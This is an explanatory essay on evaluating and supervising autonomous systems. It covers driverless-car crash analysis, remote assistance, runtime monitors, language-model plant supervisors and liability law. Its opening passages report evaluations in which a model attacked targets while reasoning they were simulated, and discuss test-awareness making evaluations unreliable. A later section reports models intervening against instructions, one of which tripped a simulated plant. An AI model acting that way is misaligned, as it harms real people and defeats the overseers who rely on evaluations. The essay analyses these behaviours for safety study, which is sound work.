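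Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A government team reached much the same view as Anthropic with its own experiments, so the pattern is unlikely to be a product of Anthropic's choices.

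XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes improved training and awareness of being tested as competing explanations for why newer models behave better. If the second is correct, good test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right for any system that cannot reliably tell a simulation from a real situation.

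### What a good driver would have done

To decide whether a car should have acted differently, investigators often compare it with a reference driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 13.4²/(2 × 7), or 12.8 metres, to stop. That leaves 7.2 metres, or just over half a second, to react.

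| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.0 m | Stops about 3 m short |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | Stops about 0.5 m short |
| 0.7 s | 9.4 m | Hits at 5.6 m/s (12 mph) |
| 1.0 s | 13.4 m | Hits at 9.3 m/s (21 mph) |
| 1.5 s | 20 m | Hits at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |

A driverless car that reacts in 0.7 seconds does much better than a person who needs one second but worse than one who needs half a second. An investigator could therefore judge the same reaction a success or a failure, depending on which person they compare the car with.

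Regulators have tried to settle that choice in advance. Guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, written for motorways, describes a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In the example above, that driver would travel more than 15 metres before braking and would hit the pedestrian at about 10.7 metres per second. The model was not meant for pedestrians, and almost any computer would pass if judged against it in a pedestrian collision.

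Waymo uses a more demanding reference driver called NIEON, who is not impaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its reaction time varies because the modelled driver responds once events have departed far enough from what they expected, so they react faster to a sudden intrusion than to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane. Waymo's researchers fitted the timing to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. In their simulations of fatal crashes, which they published in 2022, the reference driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

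No one is attentive all the time, so a car that outperforms this driver reacts better than most people would. But such models mainly describe what a driver does once a conflict has begun. In the example above, a driver who had already slowed to 20 mph because of parked vans would stop with five metres to spare, even after taking a second to react.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a queue of five cars waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The Waymo stopped almost at once,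 and a remote assistant called 911 before directing it to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo used a "peer-reviewed model" to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It did not name the paper behind the model or give the reaction times and distances used.

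Simple arithmetic can still test the claim. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and about 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The modelled human therefore began braking about 2.3 metres later than the car, a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph, which is a believable gap between a computer and an alert person. Someone another 0.2 seconds slower would have hit her at the full 17 mph, so the comparison doesn't understate human reflexes.

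But the comparison takes the car's speed as given. The car was well below the 25 mph limit at that spot, but it was only about 40 feet past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. If it had started braking at the same place from 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of the girl. A person driving at 12 mph who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the car would have hit her at about 2 mph. These figures are rough, because Waymo's speeds are approximate and the girl might not have appeared at the same distance in front of a slower car. Still, a small difference in speed would have mattered about as much as the car's faster reaction.

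A careful driver might well have gone more slowly. According to NHTSA, it was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Waymo's claim about how an attentive person would have reacted is probably true, but it doesn't establish whether the car was cautious enough. The NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the probable cause.

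### Rules instead of an imagined driver

Another approach judges the car against explicit rules. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017. In plain terms, its five rules are to keep a safe distance from the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another.

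The engineers turned these rules into formulas. A following car at speed v, behind a car at speed w, must leave a gap of at least:

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here ρ is the following car's response time, a is the fastest it might accelerate before it responds, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

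Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 metres per second. The following car has a response time of half a second and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the car in front can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. If the following car can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it must stay about 22 metres back. If that figure is 7, it must stay about 11 metres back. A car that was 15 metres back when the one in front braked hard would therefore have broken the rule only under the first assumption.

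Unlike with a reference driver, the car can check the rule continuously, and an investigator can check it again from the log without imagining how a person would have driven. Someone still has to choose the numbers, which is particularly hard for hidden pedestrians. The rule about limited visibility depends on how fast a person might come out from behind an obstacle. If engineers assume that a child could run out of every gap between parked cars, the car will have to drive very slowly on most city streets. The girl in Santa Monica was not walking, but if engineers assume that people only walk, driving 17 mph past the queue there may have been acceptable.

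### Hindsight, and judging the policy

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

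Replaying a crash invites hindsight bias, because everyone watching knows where the pedestrian will appear. The 12 mph figure for Santa Monica depends on that knowledge, so using it as the standard would be unfair. It is fair to consider the school, the children and the queue of cars, because they were there before the girl stepped out. An investigator can guard against hindsight by stopping the recording before she appears and asking assessors how fast the car should be going. Mixing in similar recordings in which nothing happened would also help.

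It also helps to judge the policy, meaning how the software responds to all situations of a given kind, as well as the one decision that ended badly. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph past a queue of cars outside a school adds about five and a half seconds per 100 metres, which seems a small delay. Driving at 12 mph on every street with parked cars would roughly double the duration of a trip that the car could otherwise make at 25 mph. The first policy is easy to defend without knowing about the collision, but the second would need much more evidence.

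Judging the policy behind a decision makes more sense for software than for people, because every car with the same software is likely to make the same choice in the same conditions, whereas a human driver who misses a pedestrian may have been tired that day. A good decision can also come from a bad policy. Anthropic's internal research model broke off its attack after recognising a real company, which looks commendable in the transcript, but the replays suggest that it was mostly luck.

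Even that 5.5% is hard to interpret. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent chance to stop, it would have about a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions. But if the replays that continued did so for a reason that would have persisted, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

A driving policy can be good on average and still be poor in one setting. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93, which is strong evidence that they drive well overall. It doesn't show whether they pass schools too fast, because that would require data on how they drive at drop-off time when no child runs out. NHTSA is investigating the cars' intended behaviour around schools at those hours as well as the collision itself. The injured girl's family could reasonably care more about the single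 decision than the overall record, and a court hearing a negligence claim would also focus on that decision.

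## Supervision by people and by software

A supervisor has to judge a car's decision while the car is moving and then act on that judgment, whereas an investigator can replay the decision as often as necessary. People supervise autonomous systems in four main roles, each with its own weakness.

| Role | When the person acts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitor | On noticing a fault | Test operator behind the wheel | Attention fades when nothing happens |
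| Fallback driver | When the system asks for a takeover | Owner of a car that drives itself on motorways | Needs time to grasp the situation |
| Remote assistant | When the system asks a question | Employee who confirms that a traffic light has no power | Many vehicles may ask at once |
| Reviewer | After the event | Auditor who samples logged sessions | Too late to prevent the first harm |

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

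The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. The operators then had to watch the automatic system for faults and take over when it failed.

Taking over requires skills that people lose when they don't use them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching the process, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

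The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm has no such preparation.

Companies install computers to make certain decisions better or faster than a person can, then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Good automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, the controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open.

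Bainbridge added that it is "impossible" to keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and cited the work of Norman Mackworth. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step around a clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these signals in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Their performance clearly declined, but "impossible" is too strong a word when they still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals. However, Mackworth's observers had about 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while someone supervising a good driverless car might wait weeks for one.

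Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms, regular practice on simulators and, where stopping is simple and cheap, automatic shutdown. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

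### How long a driver needs to take over

A car that drives itself only in some conditions may ask its driver to take over, for instance at the end of a motorway, so the manufacturer has to decide how much warning to give. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%.

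An analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were absorbed in another task and were generally faster in urgent situations. Results from simulators also differed substantially from those in real cars, which matters because much of this research uses simulators.

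Drivers taking over from an automated system can start steering before they have full control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a 2022 experiment that timed 540 takeovers in two phases. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button that gave them control, and another 3.89 seconds to regain full control of the vehicle. A car at 70 mph travels nearly 220 metres in those roughly seven seconds. The slowest driver in the second phase needed 21.2 seconds, or more than 660 metres at that speed.

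Designers can't set the warning time from the average takeover time, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. But if the warning comes very early, a driver who sees no reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more time than they need improves results up to a point, then makes them worse. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, an approach they consider promising but in need of further research.

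A fallback driver has time to respond to a lane closure that the car detects half a kilometre ahead, but not to a child who runs into the road two seconds ahead of the car. The software must handle every hazard that develops faster than the slowest likely driver can respond, so having a fallback driver does not justify weaker emergency braking.

### Remote assistance

Driverless taxis and trucks have nobody on board to take over, so they send questions to human assistants elsewhere. The vehicle's software then decides whether to act on the answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that its assistants can only give information and advice. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

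Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and their replies describe different arrangements for remote assistance. At Zoox, a robotaxi company, the assistant can see what the car detects and what it intends to do, and can suggest a path around an obstacle. At May Mobility, assistants can approve a manoeuvre the car has proposed that is outside its normal driving behaviour. Tesla goes furthest, letting staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, though they can take control only when it is almost stationary.

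Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical signal delay of 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A car at 10 mph travels more than two metres during a half-second round trip, so these delays would matter to someone steering, but they matter much less to someone deciding whether a road is closed, which takes seconds anyway.

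Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, though they have since relaxed the rule.

According to published figures, Waymo has seventy assistants on duty around the clock, which amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week, and its fleet provides about 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the assistants never paused, they could spend an average of only 1.8 minutes on each ride, so they cannot be driving the cars remotely. But the average doesn't show how often a car needs help at difficult moments. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene.

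The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. His staff doubt this because of the Austin car that passed a school bus after an assistant wrongly answered "No". A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something its software could not determine confidently.

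Remote assistants do not have to stare at a screen where nothing happens, because they work only when a request arrives. But they begin each request knowing almost nothing about what the car has been doing, the difficulty Bainbridge described for operators who take over suddenly. They may also get tired. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a shift at their desks.

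Reviewers check some of this work afterwards. Tesla audits selected sessions each week, and Waymo assistants who make a mistake cannot return to live work until they have retrained. Random sampling finds rare errors slowly. If assistants get one answer in 1,000 wrong and reviewers check 1% of answers, the reviewers will find about one mistake for every 100,000 answers given. Reviewers find errors faster if they concentrate on sessions that preceded a hard stop, a complaint or a traffic violation.

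### When every car asks at once

Suppose one assistant supports 40 cars. Each car sends a request every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. That makes 20 requests an hour, so the assistant is busy a third of the time. If the requests arrive at random, a car waits about 15 seconds on average before the assistant starts on its request.

If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and each car needed help every five minutes, the cars would make 480 requests an hour. Answering them would take eight hours of work, so the company would need eight people working without a pause, and a few more to keep waiting times short.

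If only one person is on duty, that person can answer one request a minute. If each of the 40 cars drives for five minutes between requests and then stops until it gets an answer, about 35 cars will soon be stationary at any moment, and each will wait about 35 minutes.

A company can use its staff more efficiently by pooling them across cars, as Waymo does, because the cars usually need help at different times. Pooling helps much less in a power cut, when hundreds of cars in the same city need help with the same problem at once.

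On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog.

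According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and the company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. These include ordinary delays in heavy traffic, so the number overstates how often a car was stuck waiting for an assistant. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 such cases.

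The city's records describe the consequences, although officials kept them to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

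A backlog that began around 5 p.m. can't explain why a Waymo was already in the way when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. The city also received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but didn't immediately clear the cars from the streets.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called this an "operational management failure". That fairly describes the staffing and the late suspension. But engineers had written the rule that made the cars wait for confirmation, so the software and the staffing plan were parts of one design. Waymo told Markey that its cars drive safely without an assistant's answer. Even if that is true, the cars could not always proceed without one, and a car waiting at a junction can block an ambulance.

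An expert commenting for Stanford CIS, a law school centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. An assistant who handles each car's request separately may not see that the car three places ahead has to move first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer questions. These changes may do little in an earthquake that leads cars to send different questions, and neither helps if the phone network fails and the cars can't reach anyone.

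San Francisco asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules. The city has the better argument, because its dispatchers had already struggled to reach Waymo during an emergency on 8 June 2025. They made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, also told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate remote operations (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

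### Runtime monitors and safe stops

Software can monitor a system continuously, while human supervisors get bored. A runtime monitor switches the system to a fallback when one of its checks fails. In one common design, complex software drives the vehicle and a much simpler program, such as the safety subsystem Zhao and colleagues proposed, monitors that software. Engineers can often prove that the simpler program applies the brakes whenever a stated condition is true.

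For a stationary obstacle ahead, the monitor could switch to braking when the gap is no larger than:

v(r + c) + v²/(2b) + m

Here v is the car's speed, r is the delay before the brakes work, c is the time between checks, b is the braking it can rely on, and m is a safety margin. The monitor must switch when the obstacle is 24 metres away if the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, a check every 0.1 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a margin of two metres.

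The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If it waited until the gap was 15 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 17 mph, even though the fallback worked exactly as its engineers had proved. But if the monitor switches early, it may interrupt the main software when that software might have been about to steer smoothly around the obstacle.

The proof also assumes that the fallback leads to a safe state. Stopping works for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. Engineers call the safe state a "minimal risk condition", which for a car often means pulling over to the side of the road. A drone can't just hover until its battery runs out. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection project in which a drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path and land. Shutting down a chemical plant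 stops production and creates risks of its own.

Engineers tested such monitors in the project on grasping space debris. They modelled the robot's hardware and software, wrote its requirements in a restricted form of English with precise rules about timing, and built monitors from those requirements. The requirements covered, for example, the choice of grasping point, the place of contact and the force applied. The team then deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors could detect them. A similar monitor in a simulated warehouse checked that a gantry robot kept its distance from a human worker.

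These results show that monitors can catch violations of written requirements, but not how many real faults they would catch, because engineers can inject only faults they have thought of. A monitor will also miss dangerous behaviour if the requirement it checks is too lenient.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of hazards, gives a false alarm in 1% of safe scenes, and meets a hazard in one scene out of 100,000.

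| In 100,000 scenes | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous scenes | 1 | 0.99 |
| Safe scenes | 99,999 | About 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the monitor checks one scene a second, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds and a real one roughly every 28 hours. A car that braked hard at each alarm would be undrivable, and a person who had to check each one would soon stop taking them seriously.

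Even with 100% detection, almost all alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

They could instead require two alarms in a row. If the errors in successive scenes were independent, false alarms would fall to 0.01% and detection only to 98%, so about one alarm in 11 would be real. But successive camera images are very similar. A shadow that looks like a person in one image probably looks like a person in the next, so the improvement may be much smaller. Waiting for confirmation also takes time, which can be dangerous, as it was with Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking.

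### Why the monitor and the main system may fail together

Suppose the main software misses one hazard in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. But suppose a low sun blinds a camera that both use, and such situations account for half of the hazards the main software misses. Both then miss about one hazard in 20,000, which is 50 times as often as if the failures were independent.

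A separate radar would help when sun glare blinds a camera. But the main software and the monitor may still fail together if they share a power supply, a map that omits a stop sign, or training data with too few wheelchairs. Even if two teams write the programs separately, both may assume that nobody crosses a motorway on foot. Butler and Finelli's objection about testing for independence also applies here.

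A human supervisor can also share the system's blind spot. A remote assistant who relies on the car's camera images cannot see a cyclist hidden from the camera by glare. A supervisor's independence depends on where its information comes from, whether the supervisor is a person or a program.

### Language models as plant supervisors

Some engineers want software to take over the supervisor's job. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. The plant is unstable, and its recycled gases carry a disturbance from one vessel to the others.

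Conventional controllers operated the valves. The language model supervised them and received a summary of the plant when an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It could change targets such as the reactor pressure, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, run one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down, or do nothing.

A validator checked every proposal and enforced fixed limits, such as a maximum size for a change. For most actions, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action, and vetoed the action if it would make a trip (an automatic emergency stop) more likely or push the plant too close to its limits.

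Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with each of four configurations: Claude Sonnet 5 at high and low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The plant tripped in three of these 156 runs. With only the basic controllers and no supervisor, it tripped in 15 of 39 runs.

The language models' result is less impressive when compared with those of older methods. The plant's full conventional control system had no trips in the same 39 runs and produced more than any of the models. A script with nine simple rules also had no trips. However, the models were much better at finding causes. Sonnet's final diagnosis at high effort was correct in 67% of runs, against 8% for the script.

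The models' main weakness was intervening unnecessarily. In 60 runs the plant would have recovered without help, but the models intervened in 40 of them, despite instructions to leave such disturbances alone and a forecast of what would happen if they did. The interventions were harmless in 39 of those 40 runs. In the other, GLM-5.2 made five changes that together drained a vessel and tripped the plant.

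The validator rarely intervened. It rejected three of the 468 decisions by Sonnet at high effort, all because the changes were slightly too large. When Alhazmi removed the validator, that model still completed all 39 runs. Across the four configurations, the validator rejected 53 proposals, only two of them because of the six-hour simulation.

A validator may reject almost nothing because the supervisor rarely needs it, or because it cannot detect the dangerous errors. There is evidence here for both explanations. Sonnet at high effort did equally well without the validator, but every action that led to the three trips had passed the validator's checks. The validator assessed each action separately over a six-hour period, whereas the harm came from sequences of actions and took longer to develop.

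The model and the validator also used the same simulator, so an error in it could have made both wrong. In this experiment the simulator was perfect, because it started from the exact state of the plant and included the disturbance. A real plant would provide only noisy measurements. The three trips therefore happened under unusually favourable conditions.

The information the supervisor received mattered as much as how well it reasoned. At first, the summary listed the target for the product's composition next to the measured value. In one scenario, the model did nothing while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added a line giving the gap, and the model brought the product within 0.2 points of the target. Bainbridge had similarly suggested displays that show human operators the target values.

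Alhazmi recommends checks on sequences of actions and software that blocks intervention when the forecast is good. But in a small pilot on four scenarios, a cautious filter reduced the share of time that the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. The operator would have to take over in the hard periods, after long stretches with nothing to do, as Bainbridge described. The study did not compare the models with human operators, so it can't show whether replacing the operators would make a plant safer.

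### What the law demands

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest duty of human oversight. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use the systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

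These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Cars fall under separate approval rules, so the oversight duty doesn't apply to them directly, but the EU must take it into account when it updates those rules.

German road traffic law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. In the United States, Senator Markey's staff found no federal standard for remote assistance. California's 2026 rules set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize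 Trucks and Transit*.

Training and licence requirements are easy to check, but they would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco, because even an assistant with a perfect driving record can help only one car at a time. Regulators would learn more from the longest wait during a surge in requests and from what the cars did while waiting.

Naming a supervisor makes a system safer only if that person has enough time, information and authority to change what happens. A person who needs seven seconds to respond but gets two seconds' warning cannot prevent a collision. Uber's test operator in Tempe probably had enough time, but the company had left her to watch the road alone. Supervisors who lack the means to prevent a failure can still take the blame for it, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

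Companies can measure whether their supervisors make a difference. Airports project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and count how many the staff find. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' queue, including during a simulated surge in requests, and publish the error rate and waiting times. Bainbridge warned against making automation fail artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Recorded scenes would avoid this problem because they wouldn't change how the cars behave. Waymo already trains its assistants on recordings of real events and measures their speed and accuracy, but it gave Markey no accuracy figures.

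## Liability for failure under current law

When neither the software nor its supervisors prevent a collision, the injured person needs compensation for treatment and lost wages. The most familiar route is a negligence claim, which requires proof that somebody owed the injured person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. A product liability claim depends instead on whether the product was defective. Mobility Engineering Tech's *When Autonomy Underperforms* predicts that lawyers will turn to product claims as vehicles take over the driving.

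| Route | What the injured person must prove, besides the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone's lack of reasonable care caused it | A company skips its usual tests before an update |
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its maker's own design, and this caused it | A car leaves the factory with a loose brake line |
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous, and this caused it | Every car of one model rolls over too easily |
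| Warning defect | The maker gave no adequate warning of a danger it should have known about, and this caused it | A manual omits that a sensor fails in fog |
| Strict liability for an activity | The activity caused it | A German car's keeper pays for injuries that its operation causes |

Strict liability means that the defendant has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. Most American states apply it to defective products, so a manufacturer with excellent inspectors is still liable if a loose brake line causes an injury. Liability is less strict for designs, because a court that asks whether a design was reasonable comes close to asking whether the designers acted reasonably.

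### Finding a defect in learned software

Suppose that in spring 2028 a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist. Her broken leg, lost wages and ruined bicycle cost her 50,000 in the local currency. It was dusk and her lights were off. The company had updated the taxi's software two weeks earlier. The log shows that the taxi detected her and predicted she would slow down, but she kept going.

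She probably can't prove a manufacturing defect. Every taxi in the fleet runs an identical copy of the software, so this one matched the company's design unless the installation went wrong or a camera was misaligned. A warning would not have helped her either, since she never bought or rode in the taxi.

The remaining basis for a claim is the design. In the Tempe crash, investigators could identify a rule that made Uber's software discard a pedestrian's earlier positions. In a learned system, the update may have changed millions of numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. The cyclist's lawyers may be able to say only that the network predicts badly in scenes like this one.

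Many American courts also expect a claimant to show that a safer alternative design was available. Building one would take driving data, a lot of computing and months of tests. Road testing would be impractical because injury crashes are rare. Waymo's cars have one with a cyclist about once every 30 million miles, so a rival design would need to drive about 90 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Testing in a simulator would cost less, but the defendant probably owns the best one.

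The update helps her because the previous version is an alternative design that the company has already built, tested and used. If engineers replay the log through the old version and it brakes in time, she has good evidence that a safer design existed. The company might reply that the old version was worse overall. Suppose the update prevented 30 rear-end injuries a year by reducing needless braking, but caused five more injuries to cyclists. Her lawyers would then have to argue that the company could have reduced needless braking without making the system's predictions about cyclists worse, which would again require a design that nobody has built.

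Fleet statistics may not be enough to prove causation. Suppose the old version hit a cyclist twice in every 60 million miles and the new one does so three times. If the update prevented none of the old crashes, it caused one in three of the new ones. The probability that it caused this crash is therefore a third, while American and British civil courts require more than a half. If the new rate is R times the old one, the share of crashes due to the update is:

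(R − 1)/R

The probability that the update caused the crash exceeds one half only if the update more than doubled the crash rate, so a replay of the crash is usually better evidence than crash rates. The claimant could also argue that both versions were defective, in which case she would not need to show that the update made any difference.

### The crash in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and a carmaker that meets federal safety standards can still be liable under it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced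 the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

The consumer-expectations test suits the cyclist better. Most people expect a taxi not to turn into a cyclist it has detected, and she could show that without designing a better network. California has a similar test, but its courts use it only when jurors can judge the case from everyday experience, and the company would argue that nobody has everyday expectations about how a neural network predicts cyclists' movements. If she has to use California's risk-benefit test, she needs to show only that the design caused her injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This seems sensible for learned software, because the company has the data.

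Florida law assesses a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. This is easy to apply to a ladder, which doesn't change after it is made, but an autonomous taxi may leave the factory in 2026 and receive the relevant software in 2028. An injured cyclist would want the court to use the later date, because engineers knew more by then.

She could instead sue for negligence, treating the taxi as a careless driver. A motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, did this in January 2018 after a collision with one of Cruise's test cars in San Francisco. He alleged that the car itself drove negligently by veering into a lane without regard for him. General Motors settled, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent. Some states have since specified who legally counts as the operator. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system is the operator under traffic law, so the company could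 get a ticket for the illegal turn, which would help her claim.

Riding an unlit bicycle can reduce a cyclist's damages more in some states than in others. If a jury found her 20% at fault, a Californian court would reduce damages of $50,000 to $40,000. Virginia doesn't recognise strict product liability, and a negligence claimant there who is even slightly at fault can recover nothing.

If the company withdrew the update after the crash, the injured woman could not normally use the withdrawal in federal court to prove a defect. The rule exists so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves. It would not stop her from using the old version as evidence, because that version existed before she was hurt.

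### The crash in Britain

In Britain, she would claim from the taxi's insurer, which has to pay under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 if the taxi caused the accident while driving itself. She wouldn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness, so the difficulties with learned software wouldn't affect her claim. A court could still reduce her compensation because of the lights.

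She still has to show that the taxi caused the accident, and the Act leaves the courts to decide what counts as causing it. This is easy to show if the taxi turned into her. But if the taxi stopped suddenly for a shadow and she rode into the back of it, the insurer could argue that she had followed too closely.

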